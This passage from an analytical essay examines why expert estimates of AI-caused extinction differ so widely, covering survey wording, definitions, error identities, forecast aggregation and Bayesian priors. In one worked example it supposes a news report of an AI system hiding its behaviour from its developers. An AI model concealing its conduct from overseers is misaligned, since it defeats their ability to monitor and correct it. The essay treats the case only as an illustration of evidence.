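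Suppose a tenth of the researchers who answered ESPAI's general question wrote 50% in this sense. Their answers would contribute 5 points to the mean of 16.2%, and removing them would lower it to about 12.4%. The median would stay at 5%, because the new median would be the current 45th percentile, which AI Impacts also puts at 5%. The number of 50% answers of this type is unknown, but they are unlikely to change the median much, whereas they can distort the mean and the standard deviation.

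### Different definitions of catastrophe

Suppose two people both think that by 2100 there is a 2% chance that AI causes extinction, a 6% chance that it permanently takes control without killing many people, and a 12% chance that it causes a disaster that kills over a tenth of humanity but from which civilization recovers. If one answers a question about extinction and the other a question about existential catastrophe, their estimates will be 2% and 8%. For an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the estimate is 14%. A journalist who asks about "doom" might hear 20%, which covers all of these outcomes. The estimates differ by up to a factor of ten, although the two people have the same beliefs.

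In the XPT, the median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, but only a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a few years. Comparing the superforecasters' 9% for catastrophe with the experts' 6% for extinction would wrongly suggest that the superforecasters were more worried.

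Differing definitions probably explain much of the variation among public figures, who rarely say what they mean by "doom". They explain less of the variation within the tournament. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the organisers spent about six months writing definitions, and that participants had roughly three pages defining an AI-caused existential catastrophe. In ESPAI, respondents each had to decide for themselves what counts as "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Grace lists this among the survey's weaknesses. She notes that some respondents mentioned dangers other than extinction in their written comments, and that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability they gave.

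A broader definition can also bring the estimates of opposing camps closer. In the institute's later project with sceptical and concerned participants, the organisers asked about a set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, which included extinction caused by AI and cases in which AI halves the population and greatly reduces human wellbeing. The concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. The time limit changed too, so the definition alone can't explain the smaller gap, but people who seem far apart on extinction by 2100 may be much closer on whether AI could eventually go very badly.

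### A question about other people's answers

Researchers can also report an answer as if it belonged to a different question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the first white paper from LEAP, describes three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. It reports that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would best match the "rapid" scenario, but the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030.

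The pseudonymous blogger titotal explained why this matters. Take a panelist who thinks that rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it wrongly if it does not. The average share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

A panelist who gives rapid progress a 23% probability may forecast that a much larger share of the panel, 36%, will say it happened. Her best forecast depends on the scoring rule. Under the squared-error rule that LEAP used, it is the average share she expects, 36%. Under a rule based on absolute error, it would be 20%, because the most likely outcome is that progress is not rapid and a fifth of the panel says it was. A different panelist might forecast 36% because she is nearly certain that progress will be rapid but expects most of her colleagues to deny it.

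Few respondents are likely to have done this calculation during the survey. The question was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. Some people probably gave their own probability of rapid progress and others a forecast of the vote, and nobody can now tell which answers are which.

The institute corrected the white paper, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, and made the same change in its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. It defended the question because a vote in 2030 will give a definite result to score forecasts against, whereas people may still disagree about how rapid progress has been. It added that the paper's main findings rest on many other questions. That seems fair, and this question was about the pace of AI, not extinction. But the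 specialists in forecasting or AI who wrote the paper missed the mistake, and outside readers noticed it.

### Experts compared with the public

If the AI experts in the XPT reacted to the "1 in X" format as strongly as the college graduates did, their median of 3% for extinction by 2100 would fall to about 1 in 20 million. Grace gives several reasons in AI Impacts' FAQ to doubt that the researchers behind the 5% estimate believe the risk is that small.

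Her simplest point is that 5% would be an odd way to write 0.0001%, since someone who felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. She adds that many researchers gave 10% or 50%, which would also be strange ways to write tiny numbers. This is a persuasive argument that the answers weren't just rounded, but it is less persuasive about people who have no settled number in mind. The graduates' median for extinction from any cause was also 5% before it fell sharply, so people can evidently answer 5% without holding that view firmly.

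Grace also notes that the collapse has been seen only once, as far as she knows, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable. Her last argument is that people who think about AI for years must come across other examples of rare events, so their estimates ought to fall if the format effect were real and lasting. In ESPAI, researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who had thought less. But people who find the danger plausible have more reason to keep thinking about it, so their concern may be a cause of the extra thought as well as a result of it. Years of reading about AI may also involve very few comparisons with other rare events.

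The tournament's own data provide better evidence, because both superforecasters and AI experts gave medians far below 1% for AI extinction by 2030. They could write very small percentages when they believed them, so an inability to think below 1% is unlikely to explain their much higher figures for 2100. ESPAI's extinction questions did not ask about a date so near, so its respondents cannot be checked this way.

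A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity on the institute's announcement, expected the format to affect tournament participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another reader replied that even if the format lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of a thousand instead of a million, it would make an enormous difference to policy.

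Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the experiment on superforecasters or domain experts, and no such test seems to have appeared since. The LEAP team said in late 2025 that it was testing for framing effects within its panel. In related research, *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes two other formats. In the first, forecasters give the probability of a given result. In the second, they give the value that a quantity has a given chance of staying below. Applying the second format to extinction would mean asking for the year by which the risk reaches 1%. Sceptics who think it never will could only answer "never", which would hide the differences among them.

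The level of the public's estimates is therefore not very informative, since it moved by almost six orders of magnitude within one survey. For experts, the measured effects of wording on extinction estimates are around a factor of two, and differences in definition might add a factor of ten when people answer different questions. Both are well below the factor of 48 between the lower and upper quartiles of the XPT's AI experts, who all had the same definitions. Wording is a more plausible explanation for the extreme low end of the tournament's answers. A forecaster who wrote one in a million and another who wrote one in 100 billion may both have meant only that extinction is very unlikely, so the gap between their answers may reflect how they write small numbers more than what they believe.

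## What spread implies about error

The second premise of the argument from spread is that estimates orders of magnitude apart cannot all be near the truth. A short calculation confirms this and gives the minimum error. It also shows that a group's average can be almost exactly right despite wide disagreement, and that estimates in close agreement can all be far from the truth.

### The error identity

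Suppose several people estimate a quantity whose true value is t. Call one person's estimate x and the group's average m. That person's error has two parts, the gap between the estimate and the average and the gap between the average and the truth:

x − t = (x − m) + (m − t)

Squaring both sides gives:

(x − t)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

The next step is to average this over everyone in the group. The last term is the same for everybody, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The middle term vanishes, because the people above the average are in total exactly as far from it as the people below. What remains is:

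average of (x − t)² = (m − t)² + average of (x − m)²

The average squared error of the individual estimates equals the squared error of their mean plus the square of their standard deviation.

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, applied this to groups of neural networks trained on the same task. They called the variance term the "ambiguity" and pointed out that it can be calculated from unlabelled data, meaning cases for which nobody has supplied the right answer. Similarly, anyone with the experts' extinction estimates can calculate their variance, even though nobody knows t.

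For the panel of five from earlier, the base-ten logarithms of the estimates have a mean of −2.26, which corresponds to a probability of 0.55%, and a standard deviation of 1.65. The average squared error of the individual estimates equals the square of that standard deviation plus the squared error of the mean. The second term can't be negative, so the root-mean-square error is at least 1.65 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 44, whatever the true probability is.

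| If the true probability were | The group mean would be off by a factor of | The root-mean-square individual error would be a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55% | 1 (exact) | 44 |
| 3% | 5.5 | 64 |
| 50% | 91 | 360 |
| 0.0001% | 5,500 | 12,000 |

The five answers are the same in every row, so their spread is too. Spread sets a minimum for individual error but no maximum, and it sets no limit on the error of the group mean.

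The spread also doesn't rule out that some individuals are right. If the true probability is 1%, one of the five answers is exactly right. But the highest and lowest answers differ by a factor of 50,000, so at least one of those two people must be wrong by a factor of at least about 224, the square root of 50,000.

A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the risk at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more. If the true risk is above 1.7%, everyone in the low quarter is too low by a factor of nearly 7 or more. If it is below 1.7%, everyone in the high quarter is too high by at least that much. So at least a quarter of these experts are wrong by a factor of about 7 or more, but the spread doesn't show which quarter.

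The identity also holds for percentage points. The standard deviation of ESPAI's answers about AI advances in general was 23 points, so the root-mean-square error of those researchers is at least 23 points. Grace's remark that they must each be fairly inaccurate on average rests on this arithmetic. The group mean, however, depends on the scale. The panel's mean is 12.2% in percentage points and 0.55% on the logarithmic scale, and these cannot both be exact.

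### Shared and unshared error

The social scientist Scott Page rearranges the identity so that the group's squared error equals the average squared individual error minus the variance, and calls the result the diversity prediction theorem. In *Making the Difference*, he concludes that diverse predictive models reduce collective error and that diversity matters as much as accuracy.

Romaniega (2023), a critic of this line of work, objects that ability and diversity play asymmetric roles in the formula. In the panel, for example, a more extreme answer can increase diversity and still make the group less accurate. Suppose the truth is 1% and the lowest answer falls from 0.001% to 0.00001%. The variance doubles, from 2.7 to 5.5, but the average individual error grows by even more, so the group mean moves further from the truth, from 0.55% to 0.22%.

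The identity doesn't show that everyone should adopt the group's average either, and the LessWrong post *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* criticizes attempts to draw that kind of lesson from it. The average's advantage depends on squaring the errors, which gives large misses disproportionate weight. If instead only estimates within a factor of two of the truth are useful, and the truth is 0.1%, then the panel's mean of 0.55% is useless, while a randomly chosen member has a one-in-five chance of being exactly right.

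Why spread says so little about the group's accuracy becomes clearer when errors are split into what people share and what they don't. Let B be the bias that everyone shares, V the variance of each person's error around that bias, and C the covariance between two people's errors, which is positive if they tend to err in the same direction on the same question. Page's lecture slides give the expected squared error of the average of n people:

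B² + V/n + C(n − 1)/n

The expected squared error of a single person is B² + V. By the identity, this exceeds the expected squared error of the group mean by the expected variance of the estimates, which is (V − C)(n − 1)/n. In a large group, the variance is therefore close to V − C, while the squared error of the group mean is close to B² + C. Spread measures the errors that people do not share, and these make up almost none of the group's error.

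If a thousand forecasters have no shared bias, and their independent errors have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, they will disagree enormously, but their average will typically be off by only about 0.06 orders of magnitude, or 16%. If another thousand all start from the same mistaken assumption, which makes their estimates a hundred times too high, and otherwise differ by only 0.2 orders of magnitude, they will seem to agree, but their average will be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

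Grace and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, ESPAI's respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting. They add that averages of many noisy predictions have been fairly accurate in other contexts. The survey's averages would be accurate if most of the researchers' errors were independent. If the researchers share an upward bias, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, the averages are too high. The answers could be spread this widely in either case.

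### What "the truth" means for a single event

The calculations so far assume that there is a true value. A jar contains a definite number of sweets, but it is less obvious what would make a particular probability of extinction by 2100 the true one.

One way to measure the error in the estimates is to compare them with the outcome itself, counted as 1 if AI causes extinction and 0 if it does not. The squared gap between a probability and the outcome is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy in which lower is better. The panel's average Brier score is 0.052 if humanity survives and 0.808 if it dies out, and the variance of the estimates accounts for only 0.037 of the average in either case. But if humanity survives, the person who said 0.001% gets the best score, even if the danger was serious and people were lucky. Survival also makes this comparison impossible on a logarithmic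 scale, because the outcome is then zero, which has no logarithm.

Another candidate is an objective chance, like the chance that a radioactive atom decays within the next hour. Philosophers disagree about whether large historical events have such chances. Even if they do, the chance of extinction depends on laws and safety research that do not exist yet, and people may write those laws partly in response to the estimates. Two forecasters who agree about the technology could still disagree about the chance because they expect different government policies.

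That leaves the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach. On this reading, the premise makes sense only if every ideal reasoner with the same evidence would reach the same number. Some philosophers think that a body of evidence always supports exactly one probability. Others, called permissivists, think that it can permit several, for example because the evidence doesn't determine a single prior.

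If the permissivists are right, some of the spread is not error. Suppose the evidence allows any estimate from 0.1% to 10%. Three members of the panel are then within the allowed range. The person who said 0.001% is two orders of magnitude below it, and the one who said 50% is 0.7 orders above it. The root-mean-square distance from the range is 0.95 orders, a factor of about 9 instead of at least 44.

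Permissivism cannot justify every estimate in the tournament data, though. If the range of reasonable estimates included both one in 100 billion and 92%, it would allow almost any answer, and there would be little reason to ask who is right. Anyone who thinks that evidence rules out some estimates has to accept that some of these forecasters are badly wrong.

### Reliability, validity and expertise

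Psychologists often have to judge measurements without seeing the thing they measure. Nobody can observe the quality of an essay directly, but two examiners can mark the same hundred essays. The inter-rater reliability of their marks is the correlation between them. If each mark is the sum of the essay's quality and some noise of the examiner's own, this correlation is:

r = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

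The validity of the marks is their correlation with what they are meant to measure or predict, such as the students' later success. Noise is unrelated to later success, so it can only weaken this correlation. Even if quality predicted success perfectly, the validity of one examiner's marks could not exceed the square root of their reliability, r. A reliability of 0.25 therefore limits validity to 0.5.

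High reliability doesn't guarantee any validity. Two examiners who reward neat handwriting might agree almost perfectly on grades and learn nothing about how well the students can compose an essay.

Averaging raises the ceiling because independent noise partly cancels. The average of k examiners' marks has a reliability of:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the correlation between two examiners is r = 0.25, the average of ten examiners has a reliability of 0.77 and the average of a hundred has a reliability of 0.97. The ceiling on validity rises from 0.5 for one examiner to 0.88 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. So pairs of experts may agree rather poorly while the average of a large group measures something very well.

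Averaging estimates reduces noise only to the extent that the noise is independent between experts. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, an analysis of agreement between judges, found a mean correlation of 0.60. It cites earlier correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, and concludes that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile because each additional one contributes so little. If errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging even an unlimited number of experts only reduces the squared error to 60% of one expert's.

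Reliability, measured as a correlation between raters, is hard to apply to extinction estimates because a correlation requires many cases and AI extinction is only one. Correlation also ignores constant differences in level. An examiner who marks every essay 20 points lower than a colleague still ranks the essays in the same order. Similarly, the XPT's experts and superforecasters differed about the level of risk but hardly at all about how AI compares with nuclear war.

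In 1974, the psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued that agreement between judges is a necessary condition for expertise. If everyone in a profession can measure the same thing accurately, their measurements must be similar. When they are not, some members lack the skill they claim. A critic could make nearly the same argument about expert estimates of AI extinction risk.

Einhorn's data came from pathologists who examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease. In a 1972 paper, he had reported that their overall severity ratings had almost no relation to how long 193 patients lived. But the features the pathologists noted on the slides did help predict survival when a formula combined them. The pathologists had noticed useful features and combined them badly, and measuring how far they agreed would not have revealed this.

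The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau objected to judging experts by consensus because people may agree on poor answers. They proposed scoring each judge separately, using an index that divides discrimination (how differently the judge responds to different cases) by inconsistency (how much the judge's answers vary when the same case comes up again). A doctor who gives every patient the same diagnosis scores badly, as does one who changes the diagnosis each time they see the same file. Weiss and Shanteau acknowledged that a high score doesn't prove accuracy either, since a judge can respond consistently to an irrelevant feature. Applying their index to AI risk would mean asking each forecaster about many different scenarios, and about each scenario more than once, whereas surveys mostly ask each person for a few probabilities.

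Einhorn's condition applies better to a group than to any one member. If only one of ten doctors understands a new disease, that doctor will disagree with the other nine. The disagreement proves that the ten cannot all be experts on the disease, but anyone who counted it against each doctor individually would also dismiss the one who understands it.

Agreement can also come from copying. Suppose four members of the panel read the fifth's estimate of 50% in a newspaper and adopt it. The standard deviation falls to zero, so the identity no longer guarantees any error. But the group mean rises from 0.55% to 50%. If the true risk is 1%, the group's error grows from a factor of less than 2 to a factor of 50.

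*Prompting for Policy* (2025) reports a similar case in economics. It compared a panel of human forecasters with a language model that forecast growth, inflation and unemployment under many different personas. The personas' interquartile range was mostly below 0.001 percentage points, about a hundredth of the human panel's, but their forecasts were not consistently more accurate. The two panels' errors were identical in seven of sixteen comparisons and often similar in the rest. The AI forecasts were clearly better for growth two years ahead, with a mean absolute error of 0.60 points against 0.90, and worse in some other cases. The personas agreed because a single model generated all the answers, so a thousand answers contained little more information than one.

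### Disagreement and uncertainty

Disagreement among forecasters is different from the uncertainty each of them has. Two economists might both forecast 2% inflation but think anything from −1% to 5% is possible. They agree, but both are very uncertain. If instead one is sure inflation will be 1% and the other is sure it will be 5%, they disagree, but neither is uncertain.

People can reach a consensus that they don't know something. The blog post *A Consensus but It's a Consensus of Uncertainty* (2026) describes researchers who concluded that they did not know the answer to a question about hurricanes and expected that nobody would. It suggests that a good statistical analysis could help others agree that the answer is unknown. It adds that people in some other fields don't know the answers to their questions but haven't agreed that they don't know.

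When forecasters give a range as well as a best guess, a rule called the law of total variance separates the two quantities:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts

For example, suppose Ann expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours in 2030, with a standard deviation of 5 points, while Ben expects 30%, with a standard deviation of 10. The average variance within their forecasts is (25 + 100)/2 = 62.5. The variance between them is 100, because each forecast is 10 points from the average of 20%. Uncertainty therefore makes up 38% of the total variance, and disagreement the other 62%.

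Murphy and colleagues carried out this calculation for LEAP's first three waves. On questions about quantities, they asked each expert for the values they thought the result had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. They fitted a distribution to each expert's answers and combined the distributions into one. Across all such questions, uncertainty within individual forecasts made up 49% of the total variance and disagreement between forecasters made up 51%.

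The proportions varied with the question and the date. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist, uncertainty within forecasts fell from 65% of the variance for 2025 to 53% for 2030, while the standard deviation of the combined distribution rose from 5.7 to 22 points. The experts were less certain about the later date, but the disagreement between them grew even faster. For sales of drugs discovered with AI, uncertainty within forecasts rose from 41% of the variance for 2027 to 48% for 2040, so disagreement doesn't always account for a larger share at longer horizons.

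These percentages depend partly on the shape of the fitted distributions, especially in the tails, which three answers per expert barely constrain. Murphy and colleagues therefore also report simpler figures. For work hours in 2030, the middle half of the experts' central forecasts ran from 9% to 30%. The median expert's own 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%. The typical expert's range was about as wide as the disagreement between experts, so either measure alone would understate the uncertainty.

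LEAP's split does not cover extinction, for which forecasters give a single probability instead of a range, but a version of the same law works for yes-or-no events. If someone gives an event a probability p, their forecast has a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and close to zero when p is near 0% or 100%. In ESPAI's question about AI advances in general, the mean answer was 16.2%, so the total variance is 0.162 × 0.838, or about 0.136. The variance of the answers is 0.053, so disagreement accounts for about 39% of the total. The remaining 61% is uncertainty that individual researchers expressed by choosing probabilities between 0 and 1.

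Like other measures in percentage points, that figure barely reflects disagreement about tiny risks. It also leaves out how firmly people hold their estimates. One person who says 3% may have settled on it after years of work, while another might move to 10% after an afternoon's reading. Both answers appear as 3% in the data, but an outsider would want to treat them differently.

### Whether spread predicts error in other fields

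The algebra doesn't show whether a wide spread is a useful warning of error in practice. Wide disagreement might tend to accompany large shared errors in some fields, perhaps because hard questions produce both. This can only be tested where forecasters answer many questions and then learn the results.

Economists have studied for decades how disagreement among professional forecasters relates to their uncertainty, using surveys that ask for both a best guess and the probabilities of different ranges. In 1987, Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros compared the two in American forecasts of inflation and growth. The spread of the best guesses generally understated the forecasters' own uncertainty, although the two moved together to some extent.

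In *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement*, Lahiri and Sheng (2010) split forecast errors into a part specific to each forecaster and a part caused by shocks that affect all of them, such as an unexpected oil crisis. Total forecast uncertainty equals disagreement plus the variance of the common shocks. Disagreement is therefore a good proxy for uncertainty when the economy is stable and the forecast covers a short period, because common shocks are small then. It is least reliable in turbulent times and over long horizons.

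Later work gives less support to using disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Rich and Tracy (2018), in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, measured uncertainty and disagreement for individual respondents to the European Central Bank's survey and found hardly any relationship between the two, even after allowing for how volatile the economy was. Knüppel and Krüger (2019), in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, tested the usual way of combining probability forecasts, in which more disagreement automatically makes the combined forecast less certain. They found conditions in which disagreement does not help predict the size of the error. An alternative that ignores disagreement sometimes gave clearly better forecasts, so disagreement can overstate uncertainty as well as understate it.

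Weather forecasting provides the best evidence that spread can indicate error. Since the early 1990s, forecasting centres have run their models many times from slightly different starting conditions, because small errors in today's measurements can grow into large errors next week. The average forecast tends to be more accurate when the runs in such a set, called an ensemble, stay close together than when they diverge. Meteorologists call this the spread-skill relation.

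Even in weather forecasting, spread is only loosely related to error on any given day, since a wide spread makes a large error possible but not certain. In a perfectly designed ensemble whose errors follow a normal distribution, the correlation between the spread and the absolute error of the average cannot exceed about 0.8. If the spread typically varies by 30% from day to day, the correlation is only about 0.36. Jeffrey Whitaker and Andrew Loughe found in 1998 that spread is most useful when it is unusually large or small.

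Early ensemble weather forecasts had too little spread, and the weather often fell outside the range of all the runs. Meteorologists noticed because they could compare thousands of forecasts with what happened, and they changed the ensembles until the average spread roughly matched the average error.

Panels of human experts don't show the same pattern. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) analysed 40 panels from different fields, with 698 experts and 586 questions whose answers became known. He concluded that agreement between experts does not predict how well a panel performs. When experts' best guesses more often fell on the same side of the true value, their stated ranges were less accurate, but the panel's average tended to have a smaller percentage error.

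Cooke also looked at whether experts' 90% ranges caught or missed the same answers. The experts who agreed most with their colleagues were more accurate than the others in panels that were accurate overall, but less accurate in panels that were not. Cooke finds this "hardly surprising". The result means agreement is a good sign only if one already knows that the panel is accurate. His measures of agreement also use the true answers, so nobody could have calculated them before the answers were known. This makes his result only an indirect test of whether raw spread predicts error.

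The same data show that experts in other fields also make enormous errors. The forecasters were carefully chosen specialists answering questions from their own fields, yet one panel's average forecast differed from the true value by eight orders of magnitude. As Cooke added more forecasts, the average percentage error never stabilized, because larger and larger errors kept appearing.

Earthquake hazard resembles extinction risk more than weather does, because strong earthquakes in the central and eastern United States are too rare for records to establish their probability. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the power industry's Electric Power Research Institute each asked experts about the danger earthquakes posed to nuclear plants there. The two studies' medians were fairly close, but Livermore's mean hazard was much higher at many sites because a few very high inputs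 raised it. A few very high answers raise the mean in ESPAI in the same way.

Regulators and the industry responded by setting up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), led by Robert Budnitz. Its 1997 report concluded that many of the main pitfalls in such studies were procedural rather than technical. How analysts questioned experts and combined their answers could matter as much as what the experts knew about earthquakes. SSHAC wanted experts to evaluate all the competing models instead of defending their own, with a facilitator to challenge them. A study was supposed to represent the whole range of views that informed specialists would hold, so the experts did not have to agree.

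By then Livermore had questioned its experts again, and its new results were much closer to EPRI's, so much of the original gap had come from the method. But the smaller gap did not prove that the new figures were right, because there had been no series of large earthquakes to check them against.

Extinction forecasting lacks most of what makes spread useful in these fields. A weather centre can compare a new spread with a new error every day, and an economic survey can do so every quarter. Extinction forecasting has one spread and no measured error. Repeating the survey is of limited help, because the spread-skill relation compares times when forecasters disagree a lot with times when they disagree a little, and ESPAI's standard deviation barely changed between 2022 and 2023.

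The spread also has a different source. Meteorologists design the differences between runs to match the known errors in their measurements, so the spread represents a specific kind of uncertainty, but nobody designed the differences between people who forecast extinction. These forecasters chose to take part, read many of the same books and blogs, and some of them know one another. Economists can estimate the size of common shocks from past recessions, but there is no record from which to estimate the error that extinction forecasters share. That error could be larger than all the disagreement between them. If a future survey found that the spread had halved, an outsider would have to ask whether the respondents had learned something new about AI or had just seen one another's answers.

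## Differing priors, differing evidence and noise

The lack of evidence about AI extinction does not by itself explain why forecasters disagree. Forecasters who start from the same probability and learn almost nothing will stay close to that probability, and therefore to one another.

### Scarce evidence and a common prior

Suppose twenty doctors all know that 3% of patients with a certain symptom have a rare disease. Each doctor runs a different test on the same patient, and all the tests provide almost no evidence. If the doctors are well calibrated, all twenty will give an estimate close to 3%. A doctor who says 30% has either treated a weak test as a strong one or started from a figure other than 3%.

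Log-odds make this exact, because evidence simply adds to them:

log-odds after the evidence = log-odds of the prior + log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

If two people share a prior, their odds differ by the same factor as their likelihood ratios. If each person's evidence shifts those odds by at most a factor of two in either direction, no one's odds can be more than four times anyone else's. The lower and upper quartiles of the XPT's AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 were 0.25% and 12%, a 54-fold difference in odds. If experts at the two quartiles shared a prior, their likelihood ratios would also have to differ by a factor of 54, which is more than weak evidence could produce.

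Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give a way to calculate how much evidence forecasters would need to have seen to produce a given spread of estimates. They imagine a pool of small pieces of information, some favourable to an event and some unfavourable. The sum of these pieces determines whether the event happens. Each forecaster sees part of the pool and reports the correct probability given that part. In their version, forecasters start at 50%, stay there if they see nothing, and reach 0% or 100% if they see everything. The table shows the same calculation with a prior of 3%, the median answer of the XPT's AI experts.

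| Share of all the information that a forecaster sees | Middle half of the estimates this could produce | Ratio of upper to lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5% to 3.4% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.4% to 3.9% | 2.9 |
| 50% | 0.04% to 2.4% | 55 |

In the last row, most estimates are below 3%, but a few are high enough to keep the average at 3%. Forecasters who share some information would differ less than the table suggests. So for the AI experts' quartiles to differ by a factor of 48, each expert would need to have at least about half of all the information that will settle whether AI causes extinction, which is incompatible with the view that the evidence is scarce.

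Economists find the same thing in ordinary forecasting. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models forecasters whose shared information has gone out of date. Their forecasts all drift toward the long-run average, so disagreement falls even as each forecaster becomes less certain.

If the experts shared a prior and were well calibrated, they would agree when evidence was scarce. The wide spread therefore requires different priors, noise, or strong evidence that only some of them have.

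### The same evidence and different priors

Different priors fit best with the idea that evidence is scarce. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% and a worried colleague at 25%. They read about an AI system that hid its behaviour from its developers, and both agree that such a case is three times as likely if AI will one day cause extinction as if it won't.

The sceptic's odds rise from 1:999 to 3:999, a probability of about 0.3%. The colleague's rise from 1:3 to 3:3, which is 50%. The colleague's odds are 333 times the sceptic's both before and after they read about the case, but the gap in percentage points doubles from about 25 to about 50. An onlooker might think the news had polarised them, although they agree completely about what it means.

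If both saw seven independent pieces of evidence of this strength, the sceptic would reach 69% and the colleague 99.9%. The ratio of their odds would still be 333, but both would consider extinction more likely than not. More evidence can therefore make the difference between their priors unimportant without removing it. When evidence is scarce, their estimates still reflect that difference, but the scarcity doesn't explain why their priors differed.

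Estimates may differ partly because people deal with ignorance in different ways. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal imagines asking a friend called Ed for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption within 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's is about 700 times too high. Someone equally ignorant might assume that dramatic things hardly ever happen and say one in a million.

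Estimates of extinction risk also lack the limits that background knowledge places on most guesses. titotal compares them with guesses about the population of Tanzania. Someone who has never looked it up still knows that it is more than ten thousand and less than a few billion, a range of about five orders of magnitude. Background knowledge sets no such lower limit on the probability of an unprecedented event, so two people with different habits of estimating can end up much further apart.

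### One pair of estimates, four explanations

Suppose one forecaster says 1% and another says 10%. The table lists four possible explanations and, for each, what an outsider who knew it was correct should conclude.

| Explanation | How the two estimates arose | What the outsider should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Both aimed at the same value, and one missed low while the other missed high | The risk is about 3%, the midpoint in log-odds |
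| Noise and a shared bias | As above, but both also overstate the odds tenfold | The risk is about 0.3% |
| Private evidence | Both started at 0.5% and found independent evidence, with likelihood ratios of 2 and 22 | The risk is about 18% |
| Different priors | They started at 0.1% and 1.1% and saw the same evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 10 | The outsider's own odds should rise tenfold |

The most surprising answer is 18%, because it is higher than either estimate. Both forecasters found a reason to raise their odds above the common starting point, so an outsider who hears from both has two reasons to raise theirs. The two estimates alone don't show which row is correct, so they could support a conclusion of 0.3% or 18%.

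Statisticians have a formal model for each kind of explanation. The oldest, the measurement-error model, assumes that the event has a true probability and that each forecaster observes it with random error, usually on a scale such as log-odds. Averaging is then the natural way to combine the forecasts. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar find this model hard to believe as an account of how people forecast, because everyone would have to be applying the same method to the same data and making many small mistakes.

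Their own partial-information model attributes disagreement to what each forecaster knows, or chooses to use. They illustrate it with a basket that contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Somebody draws one of the coins, and two forecasters each see it land heads. Each should put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the best combined estimate is also 2/3, but if they saw separate flips, it rises to 4/5. The individual forecasts are the same in both cases, so an analyst combining them has to know or assume how much the forecasters' information overlaps. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) makes the same point about averages, since any weight given to a forecast applies equally to its shared and private information.

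Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, combine these ideas. In their model, an event happens if an unseen quantity Z* is above zero, and each forecaster relies on an imperfect reading of it, Z. Three quantities then describe a group of forecasters:

bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*

information = covariance of Z with Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z with Z*

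Their example is again about coins. A researcher flips a fair coin twice, and forecasters estimate the chance of two heads. Someone who has seen neither flip should say 25%. Someone who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is bias. A forecaster who sees the first flip should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. Another forecaster, who mistakes an unrelated coin for the first flip, will also say 50% half the time and 0% half the time, so the two sets of forecasts vary by the same amount. The variation is all information in the first set and all noise in the second, but only comparing the forecasts with the results of many rounds would show which is which.

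Satopää and colleagues call it "difficult, arguably impossible" to separate noise from bias for a single event. In simulated forecasts, their method's estimates became more precise as the number of questions rose from 10 to 200. They then applied the method to a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament, where each comparison between groups used 87 to 191 questions with known answers. Training, teamwork and the selection of top performers all improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise, and this was true even of training designed to reduce bias. A simulated group built to resemble untrained forecasters had five times as much noise as information.

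Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging improves geopolitical forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. If extinction forecasters are similar, much of their spread is noise, and averaging would remove a good deal of it. But the geopolitical questions were about events at most a few months away, on which forecasters had plenty of news. Noise could account for quite a different share of the spread in forecasts of extinction by 2100.

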